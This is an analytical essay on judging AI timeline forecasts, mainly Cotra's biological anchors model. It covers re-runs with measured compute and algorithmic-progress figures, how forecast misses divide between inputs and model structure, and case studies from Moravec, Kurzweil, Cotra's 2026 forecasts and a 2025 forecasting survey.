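The seven years of model error depend on Crox's judgement, which he substituted for Davidson's, and not on a measurement, because nobody has observed the true requirement. Crox admits that his 2.5% is hard to ground in data. In his conservative scenario, the systems of 2024 could automate 1% of research tasks and the gap to full automation is eight orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement at 1e35, only a tenth of Davidson's. By rough interpolation, a change of that size would account for about two years instead of seven. The four years for the inputs are more secure, since anyone who accepts Epoch AI's measurements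 will get a similar figure from Davidson's model.

### Does correcting the growth rates give 2030?

Alexander writes that Davidson's model estimates AGI in 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers, but doesn't mention that 2030 is the mean of three scenarios that all use a lower requirement than Davidson's. Changing only the growth rates gave late 2034, so the new rates produced only about half of the ten-year shift that Alexander credits to them.

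The simplest input-driven model supports his version, but it assumes constant growth, and Davidson's model does not. In the simple model, the wait is inversely proportional to the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Davidson's model starts in 2022, so the original wait was 18 years. Raising growth from 2.5-fold a year, Crox's figure for the original model, to 12-fold would cut the wait to less than seven years and give 2028. Alexander's figures of 3.6 and 10.7 would give 2031. In Davidson's model, however, much of the growth comes late, when investment surges and AI takes over research, and faster growth in the early years probably shortens that phase much less.

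The two figures for the old growth rate, 2.5 and 3.6, describe different things. Crox's 2.5 comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, which have physical compute growing about 1.9-fold a year as the world spends more on chips and uses more of them for training. Better algorithms contribute a factor of about 1.25, and cheaper hardware contributes the small remainder. Alexander's 3.6 summarises Cotra and Davidson together. With algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year, it implies that compute grows 2.8-fold, so the two figures differ mostly in how fast compute grows.

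Neither rate holds for the whole forecast, so any comparison of "the assumed growth rate" with reality has to specify which years it covers. Davidson capped the share of chips used for training at 10%, and with his original settings physical compute grows only about 25% a year after 2029. After Cotra's slowdown in 2025, compute and algorithms together grow 2.5-fold a year for her medium-horizon anchor, which is coincidentally the same as Crox's figure.

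### Re-running the medium-horizon anchor

The simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor gave 2045 with Cotra's own numbers. In the version corrected with real inputs, the compute requirement starts at 3e34 FLOP in 2020 and falls by a factor of three each year. Training compute starts from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and grows fivefold a year until a run costs 1% of US GDP, or about $300 billion, around the end of 2030. After that, it grows only as GDP rises and chips get cheaper.

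A threefold yearly gain is close to several published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI estimates that the required compute halves every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold gain a year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses about fourfold a year.

But Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress stops this anchor's requirement from falling below 3e31 FLOP. With threefold progress a year, the requirement reaches that limit in 6.3 years, in the spring of 2026, instead of the 20 years it takes at her rate.

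| Corrected inputs | Limit kept | Limit removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2045 | 2043 |
| Algorithms only | 2045 | 2032 |
| Compute only | 2038 | 2038 |
| Both | 2036 | 2029 |

With the limit in place, correcting algorithmic progress does not change the date. Algorithmic progress reaches the limit in 2040 on Cotra's own curve and in 2026 at the faster rate, but in both cases the developer cannot afford 3e31 FLOP until 2045.

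The limit therefore determines which input appears to be at fault. With the limit, the corrections move the date by about nine years, and compute accounts for roughly eight of them when we average over both orders of applying the corrections. Without it, the corrections move the date by about 13 years, and algorithms account for nine of them. Alexander's diagnosis that one wrong rate for algorithmic progress spoiled the forecast depends on removing the limit.

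Hadshar found that the full model was similarly insensitive when she tested the superforecasters' inputs. She lengthened the halving time for algorithms, to allow for slower progress on a broad task than on image recognition, but kept Cotra's limits, and the results changed little.

A faithful re-run thus has to change the model's structure as well as its inputs. Keeping the limit on algorithmic progress implies that better algorithms cannot further reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model after the spring of 2026. For the short-horizon and lifetime anchors, where Cotra allowed only a hundredfold gain, the same rate of progress would have reached the limit in early 2024. These dates are hard to believe, but removing the limit discards part of Cotra's view of how difficult transformative AI is. The measured gains do not strictly refute that view, because they are reductions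 in the compute needed to match existing systems, and the limit applies to a system that nobody has trained.

A much higher estimate of algorithmic progress makes the problem worse. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the least compute any developer has needed to reach a given capability falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, algorithmic progress would have reached the medium-horizon limit before the end of 2021. Without the limit, affordable compute would have passed the median requirement in 2024. Since no transformative model appeared, either the estimate does not apply to transformative AI or Cotra's requirement was too low. If the requirement was too low, the model error would be in the opposite direction from the one Crox inferred when he lowered Davidson's requirement.

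### Other choices in the re-run

The date of 2029 also depends on growth that has not happened yet. If both trends have held through 2026 but Cotra's slower rates apply from 2027, still without the limit, the medium-horizon date is 2035. The difference of about six years comes from a new projection of growth after 2026, not from real inputs. If the trends continue, the training run in late 2029 would cost around $100 billion, the amount Cotra expected a company to spend in 2040.

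The predicted date is less sensitive to the growth rate of compute. Across Epoch AI's interval of four- to sixfold growth a year, it stays between mid-2029 and spring 2030.

The base year matters much more. The calculation starts counting algorithmic progress in 2020 because Cotra stated her requirement for 2020 algorithms. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, doubts that the requirement belongs to that year. Cotra judged how far machines fall short of the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

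At Cotra's slow rate of progress, the choice of base year hardly mattered. At threefold a year, moving the base year back to 2010 divides the requirement by about 59,000, and the medium-horizon date becomes 2025. Moving it forward would delay the date in the same way. Schneider-Joseph's objection does not apply to the scaling constants or the ratio of computation to parameters, which did come from the networks of the time. But it means that the evaluator needs to know when algorithmic progress began to count, as well as its correct rate.

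In 2020, Cotra excluded compute requirements for transformative AI so low that somebody would already have met them. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to about 2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 20 times the median of the lifetime anchor. Applying her rule again now would remove most of that anchor and part of the short-horizon anchor, and move the overall median somewhat later. This update belongs in a new forecast but not in a test of the 2020 model, because the absence of transformative AI since 2020 is part of the outcome and Cotra could not have used it.

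With a median near 2050, Cotra thought that possible delays to transformative AI would roughly balance other routes that could bring it forward. According to Epoch AI, she expected obstacles such as regulation to matter more for early dates and other routes to matter more for distant ones. When a re-run moves the median to around 2030, her reasoning would therefore put transformative AI later than the calculation does.

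### The superforecasters' inputs

Hadshar had already run Cotra's model with different inputs and found the opposite result. She used the XPT superforecasters' medians for the price of compute, spending on the largest training run and algorithmic progress, and kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
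| XPT, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| XPT, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| XPT, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative rows use the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges. Even the aggressive inputs gave later dates than Cotra's. The median inputs moved the forecast date for transformative AI about 40 years later, with no change to its assumed requirements.

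Spending caused most of the delay. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation, with the limit on algorithmic progress still in place, the superforecasters' spending figures alone move the date from 2045 to 2065. Their price figures alone move it to about 2050, and all their inputs combined move it to 2080. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, but this made little difference once the requirement reached its limit.

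The inputs do not match Cotra's exactly. The tournament asked about image recognition only until 2030, and Hadshar extended the answer to 2100. She also applied the spending growth expected between 2024 and 2050 to the whole period from 2025. The other experts in the tournament gave forecasts about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's, but their inputs led to similar results, except for the most aggressive ones, which gave a 51% chance by 2050.

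The superforecasters, whose inputs gave a date of 2090, predicted those inputs worse than Cotra did. They started from 2.5e25 FLOP, a twentieth of Grok 4's compute, and expected spending to grow very slowly from there. In 2022, someone could still have presented 2090 as a correction of Cotra by forecasters with excellent track records. A calculation like this is a full re-run only when the new inputs come from recorded data, and nobody has that for the years after 2026.

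Hadshar's comparison also shows that the superforecasters disagreed with Cotra mostly about things other than these inputs. With their median inputs, her model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. Their estimate was lower even though the survey required only a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, while Cotra's definition implies growth of about 32% a year. With Cotra's own inputs, the probability for 2070 lies between her 46% for 2050 and her 78% for 2100. The superforecasters' inputs therefore cut the odds by a factor of seven at most, and their other disagreements with the model cut the odds by a further factor of 14.

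The 40-year delay depends on Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, in which most of the probability lies many orders of magnitude above the training runs of 2025. The inputs would hardly change the forecast of someone who assumed a much lower requirement. Hadshar notes that even the superforecasters' figures are compatible with very early dates if the requirement is low enough.

### Comparing a re-run with opinion

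Nobody has reached the milestone, so these dates can only be compared with current expectations. Alexander was satisfied with 2030 because it "matches the current vibes". He wrote this in February 2026, when by his account most estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Such opinions change quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, short timelines spread in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and lost support later in 2025. It says they returned in early 2026, when many experts suddenly expected an imminent intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI). Compared with these opinions, a re-run with a fixed result would have looked too late, then too early, then too late again.

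The experts also disagree with each other at any one time. The medium-horizon date of 2029 is about two years later than the 2027 that Lifland and colleagues now expect for AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, but about 20 years earlier than the median expert date of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Whether the model's date appears too late or too early therefore depends on the choice of experts. The two groups also forecast different milestones, neither of which was Cotra's tenfold increase in economic growth.

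Agreement with current opinion also isn't independent support for the model. Many of today's forecasters learned from biological anchors to compare effective compute with the amount required for transformative AI, and they use the same Epoch AI measurements as the re-runs. If that shared approach is wrong, a re-run and the opinions it matches could both be wrong.

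## Is algorithmic progress an input or part of the model?

The verdict on biological anchors depends on whether the evaluator treats algorithmic progress as an input or as part of the model. In the re-run of the medium-horizon anchor without Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress, using real figures moved the forecast date about 13 years earlier. Compute accounted for about four of those years and algorithms for nine. If algorithmic progress is an input, Cotra had a good model with bad numbers, but if it is part of the model, most of the 13-year correction is to the model.

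Dollars and FLOP are clearly inputs, because they can be counted without observing any AI system. Algorithmic progress can be measured only by what the resulting systems can do, but many writers also call it an input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithmic advances as one of three inputs, alongside compute and data, but adds that they can "enable qualitatively new capabilities". Such an effect is hard to express as a saving of compute.

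### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Economists have a similar problem with technology. In 1957 Robert Solow proposed taking the growth in an economy's output, subtracting the part that additional capital and labour could account for, and attributing the rest to technical change. If output grows by 3% and extra machines and workers account for 2 percentage points, the remaining 1 point is the Solow residual. It also contains errors in the data and anything else the economist left out, which is why Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance".

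Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare algorithmic progress to this residual. The usual method assumes that

capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

and finds efficiency by dividing capability by compute. Whatever compute does not explain then counts as better algorithms. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, shows what can go wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, although somebody first had to train the large model.

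The formula can fit any history, which is a serious problem for anyone judging a forecast. If capability grows faster than the mapping allows, the evaluator can raise the estimate of algorithmic efficiency until the two agree and call the difference an input error, so no outcome could show that the mapping is wrong.

AI researchers can measure part of the residual directly because, unlike economists, they can rerun old methods. Nobody can rebuild the economy of 1957 with today's technology, but a researcher can train a 2012 network and a 2019 network on the same images and compare the FLOP each needs to reach the same accuracy.

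Both methods also assume that improvements multiply. Solow's formula has better technology raising output by the same proportion whatever the amount of capital and labour, and the AI formula has better algorithms helping small and large training runs equally. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which algorithms (A) help only as far as there is enough training compute (T) to exploit them:

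capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A stays at 100 while T rises from 10 to 100. Capability then rises from 100 to 10,000. Dividing by compute gives an efficiency of 10 before and 100 after, so the residual shows tenfold algorithmic progress even though no algorithm improved.

### What the measurements hold fixed

Cotra's main source, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), is the closest to a controlled experiment. Hernandez and Brown retrained networks to match AlexNet's accuracy, which was 79.1% on a standard test that allows five guesses per image. The best network of 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet and half the arithmetic per pass. Together these cut the computation 44-fold, equivalent to halving it every 16 months.

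The 44-fold saving was reported without a confidence interval, but it is sensitive to details. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping it there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Changing how quickly the newer networks adjusted their parameters during training often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

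The paper also contained faster rates. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. For a harder target in image recognition, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. This counts somewhat against Alexander's explanation that AlexNet misled Cotra because matching it had become easy. The choice of images over language seems to have mattered more.

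In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used statistics instead of retraining. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with a time trend:

error = a / (N × g^t)^α + b / (D × h^t)^β

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the number of years since a base year. The factors g and h describe how much better each year's methods use parameters and text, while a, b, α and β are constants. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g × h each year. Performance is measured by how well a model predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia and another standard collection. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is estimated to halve every 8.4 months, with an interval equivalent to efficiency gains of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year.

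Developers improved their algorithms and enlarged their training runs at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain that large in their data. Their method also cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, pointed out that the formula treats all developers as equally skilled in any given year. According to Epoch AI, dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

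In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the missing gains. They removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, and compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the older design. Together, the tested innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year.

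On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and the better balance between model size and training text that DeepMind found with Chinchilla, both of which help large runs most. A developer limited to 1e16 FLOP might have gained only 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. The extrapolation is long because the largest LSTM runs in the experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the runs of 2023.

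The measured rate also depends on the system chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same refinement, mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to a plain transformer, because their advantage over it stays at twofold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a useful way to picture the difference on a plot of capability against the logarithm of training compute. An innovation that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale shifts the line sideways, and an evaluator can correct for that with a single multiplier, as for cheaper chips. An innovation that helps large runs more makes the line steeper. This changes the relationship between compute and capability, so it belongs to the mapping.

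It also affects the order of corrections in the re-run. Correcting algorithms alone gave a date of 2032, but this combined threefold yearly algorithmic gains with the slow growth in compute that Cotra assumed. If the gains depended on faster growth in compute, that combination could not have happened, and the evaluator should correct compute first. Compute then accounts for about five of the 13 years and algorithms for eight, though some of those eight may also be an effect of larger training runs.

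The newest estimates disagree more than the older ones:

- In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike most earlier figures, it includes post-training, the further training that follows the main run on text.
- *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability.
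- Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, pools estimates that hold performance fixed. It finds that the cost of running models has improved at nearly the same rate as pretraining efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly gain in running costs at about threefold, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

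Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher holds fixed. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives yearly gains of roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold for predicting text and answering general knowledge and science questions, but more than tenfold for mathematics and coding.

| Source | Performance held fixed | Method | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | Retraining | 1.7x | No interval |
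| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text | Statistical fit | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text, compared with an LSTM | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1x | Varies with scale and comparison |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General capability, with post-training | Judgement from several estimates | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The forecast date depends heavily on the choice among these figures. With compute corrected and no limit on algorithmic progress, a twofold yearly gain puts the medium-horizon date in 2032, a threefold gain in 2029, a tenfold gain in late 2026 and a fiftyfold gain in 2024. That eight-year spread is twice the four-year shift from correcting compute.

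### Why Cotra expected slower progress

Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years were longer than any Hernandez and Brown had measured. Astral Codex Ten quotes her reasons. She doubted that gains on a narrow, easily scored task would fully carry over to a model that nobody could yet train. She also thought such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, before its total requirement halved. In addition, she relied on Christiano's reading of an older study of six fields of computing, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She noted "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the figures.

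Hernandez and Brown gave a reason to adjust in the opposite direction. They thought efficiency might improve fastest before anyone has demonstrated a capability, because the first working system often replaces methods that would have needed far more compute. For example, scaling up an earlier game-playing network to match AlphaGo might easily have taken a thousand times as much compute. Nobody has built a transformative model, so if they were right, progress towards one may be faster than the AlexNet figures show.

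Cotra's adjustment was a judgement about how well progress on known tasks carries over to an unknown one, so it belongs to the mapping even if the 16-month figure counts as an input. The later measurements don't show whether the adjustment was wrong, because they all cover tasks AI can already do.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem step by step before answering. These models use much more compute for each answer, and biological anchors has no variable for this extra compute.

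Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the gain by how much more training compute a conventional model would need to match a reasoning model's test scores. It estimates this from a curve fitted to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's conventional models. To match o1 on PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute. Across several models and tests, the gain was around tenfold but ranged from nothing to a hundredfold, and about 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

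For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the gain came from the new training and half from thinking for longer, which increased the model's output 10- to 20-fold. If the total gain is tenfold, each half is a factor of about three.

Alexander acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten that reasoning models changed the trend in 2024. But he thinks the change was probably too small to matter in a forecast that spans a dozen orders of magnitude, and that it falls short of the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. On this reading, the mapping still holds, and Cotra's main mistake was her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress.

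His critics reply that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT models used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, whereas GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. If capability kept rising anyway, training compute no longer explained it in the way Cotra's model assumed. Some evidence supports the critics. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, and the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

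Alexander is probably right about the size of the effect. A one-off tenfold gain moves the medium-horizon date by about two and a half years at Cotra's rates and by only ten months at the corrected rates. Even a hundredfold gain would move it by about five years at her rates, well short of the 13-year correction. Longer thinking also costs money each time someone uses the model, and on hard tasks it can cost more than hiring a person.

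The critics have a better case about the kind of change. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that reasoning training can't really be quantified as efficiency. Others object that a small reasoning model can match a larger conventional one, which is what a gain in efficiency means. That objection holds for tasks that a larger conventional model could have done. For other tasks, the equivalent conventional training run may not be possible, and Epoch AI concedes that there isn't enough text for one many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's.

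The most defensible answer is to divide the gain. Compute spent on answering is a physical input, since anyone can count it without looking at the answers. Leaving it out of the model was an error in the mapping, like leaving out training data. Algorithmic efficiency is the improvement that remains when answering compute is held constant. Any ability that conventional training could not have produced at any scale is a change to the mapping. The division cannot be exact, because longer thinking helps much more after the new training.

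### Reporting three parts

An evaluator can avoid having to choose one side by reporting three parts of a miss instead of two:

forecast − outcome = physical inputs + algorithmic efficiency + requirement

Physical inputs include spending, chip prices, raw compute and the amount of data. Algorithmic efficiency is the measured saving in compute at a stated level of performance, on a stated scale and compared with a stated older system. The requirement covers the rest of the mapping from inputs to the milestone, including any assumption about how well measured progress carries over to the milestone. The estimate of algorithmic progress has to come from evidence other than the forecast's error. Otherwise the evaluator can choose whatever rate makes the requirement look right.

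The medium-horizon anchor shows how much depends on the middle part. The table uses threefold yearly gains, no limit on algorithmic progress and two hypothetical arrival dates for transformative AI. It averages over the order of the first two corrections and leaves the requirement until last. Positive numbers are years by which an error made the forecast too late:

| Arrival | Physical inputs | Algorithmic efficiency | Requirement | Total miss |
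|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 16 |
| 2035 | 4 | 9 | −5 | 8 |

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the inputs explain 13 years of the 16-year error when algorithms count as an input, but only four when algorithms count as part of the model, which leaves 12 years to the model. If it arrives in 2035, the classification also changes the direction of the model error. With algorithms as an input, the model was five years too early, but errors in the inputs offset this. With algorithms as part of the model, it was four years too late.

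Keeping Cotra's limit changes the division again. With arrival in 2027, compute then accounts for about eight years, algorithms for about one and the requirement for more than nine. Whether algorithms count as an input or as part of the model makes little difference here, because under the limit most of the disagreement about algorithms becomes a disagreement about the requirement. An evaluator therefore has to report the limit along with the rate.

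## Which misses cannot be blamed on the inputs?

Evaluators can't yet clearly judge the mapping from compute to capability in Biological anchors, because transformative AI has not arrived and the result depends on how they treat algorithms. Other forecasts are easier to judge. If the hardware arrived on schedule but the capability did not, the mapping was wrong. If a forecast covers only a few months, spending and compute have little time to depart from expectations, so a large error probably has another cause.

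### Computers as powerful as a brain

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists predictions by three early forecasters who compared computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010 on supercomputers and in 2030 on personal computers, and he later moved his forecast to 2040. In 1999 the inventor and writer Kurzweil predicted that it would come by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds that it will come by 2028.

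Moravec and Kurzweil also published hardware projections. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 1e13 operations a second to match the brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated 2e16 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection.

| Projection | Operations per second | Expected | Arrived |
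|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988, $10 million supercomputer | 1e13 | 2010 | 2003 |
| Moravec 1988, $1,000 personal computer | 1e13 | 2030 | 2017 |
| Kurzweil 1999, supercomputer | 2e16 | 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil 1999, $1,000 personal computer | 2e16 | 2020 | Not yet |

The hardware Moravec forecast arrived early. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that performed 1e13 operations a second and cost about $5 million. By 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast. Re-running his supercomputer forecast with the real hardware therefore moves it from 2010 to 2003, which makes it less accurate. Even if the AI of late 2026 counts as human-level, the model error is 23 years. The forecast missed by only 16 years because his hardware projection was seven years too pessimistic, which offset part of the model error.

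Moravec's forecast would still have failed if he had used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. Cotra's later estimate of 1e15 operations per second is a hundred times his, and IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached it in 2008. The mistake was to assume that human-level AI would follow once a computer matched the brain's computing power.

A current model can also roughly match a person at a task while using far less computing power than a brain. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra compares a ten-year-old's brain, at about 1e15 FLOP per second, with a leading model, at perhaps 4e11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, the model would use about 4% of the brain's computing power. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra considers close to a typical ten-year-old's time.

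The early forecasts left out the compute needed for training, which Cotra later added. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as Cotra attributes to a brain over 32 years. No developer could have afforded that much compute in 2003, and nobody knew how to use it.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 may still prove right, but the hardware would not fully explain why. In 2025 a $2,000 graphics card performed about 1e14 ordinary operations a second, so $1,000 bought roughly a 400th of what he had expected for 2020. If price-performance keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, a $1,000 computer will reach the level he expected around 2040. He allowed nine years between affordable hardware and human-level AI, so correcting the hardware date moves his forecast to about 2049. If human-level AI did arrive in 2029, his 20-year error about the hardware date would have been offset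 by an equal error about the lag between hardware and AI.

Starting from supercomputers instead moves Kurzweil's date by only three years, to 2032. His record therefore depends on which computer the evaluator thinks matters. The supercomputer is the better comparison because AI companies train and run their models in data centres, but choosing it is a judgement about the mapping, not a correction to the hardware figures.

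*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the track record of this approach "surprisingly good" compared with what these forecasters' contemporaries would probably have said. That is a fair defence of the dates, since someone who watched computing power in 1999 had a better reason to expect AI in the 2020s than someone who thought it would take centuries. But the track record is weak evidence for the mapping, because the two most impressive dates have not arrived yet and the three forecasters used the same basic method. Legg's date is listed without a hardware projection, so if it misses, nobody can tell from that entry alone how much of the error came from the inputs and how much from the model. Moravec's 2010 date failed, and it is the only one of the three dates he and Kurzweil first gave that has passed.

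### A forecast that looked wrong after two months

In mid-January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, published her forecasts for the end of the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. One was for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

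In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts. By early March, Cotra was guessing in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Unexpected growth in compute can't plausibly explain a revision of that size. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year while training compute grew about fivefold. Even on the very generous assumption that compute caused all the growth in time horizons, reaching 100 hours instead of 24 would take about seven times as much compute as expected. Companies plan data centres and order chips long in advance, so a surprise that large is unlikely, and Cotra didn't report one. She changed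 her mind because of what the new model could do.

Her explanation is that she extrapolated the wrong trend. All three of these start from the same five hours:

| Period used for the trend | Horizon doubles every | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra remembered the long trend as two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, and raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. She now thinks using only the previous year would have been better. But for compute after 2018, the steep recent trend was a poor guide and a longer one worked better. There is no general rule about how far back to look, so choosing the period is part of the mapping.

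The size of the miss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 19 longest tasks. Wiblin (2026) writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale. It may therefore be impossible to tell exactly how far above 24 hours the horizon is.

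Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 give a second reason to blame the mapping. For each of five kinds of task, she named one achievement she thought about 80% likely by December and one she thought about 20% likely. In August, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, and several AI systems had perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

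If faster growth in inputs had been the main cause, AI should have managed most of these tasks earlier than forecast, although not necessarily by the same amount. The uneven results fit better with a mistake about which abilities improve fastest. Cotra points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

### Right about benchmarks, wrong about revenue

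A larger test comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, opened in late 2024. It asked 421 people to forecast the end of 2025. Most had found it through social media or a newsletter, and half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
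|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

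(On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of a strong human solution.)

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Accurate forecasts over one year do not validate a mapping from compute to benchmark scores, because most people who explained their forecasts extrapolated earlier scores or argued from what companies were likely to work on. Some also had help from recent news, since OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

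About half of the revenue forecast's large error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the updated figure. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for 48% of the miss and underestimated growth for the other 52%.

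Cotra did much the same. She came third in the survey and slightly overestimated most benchmarks, but she expected only about $17 billion in revenue. Some people, including Cotra, confused annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) with the total for the year. She concluded that this hadn't affected her answer, because she had simply multiplied the survey's starting figure.

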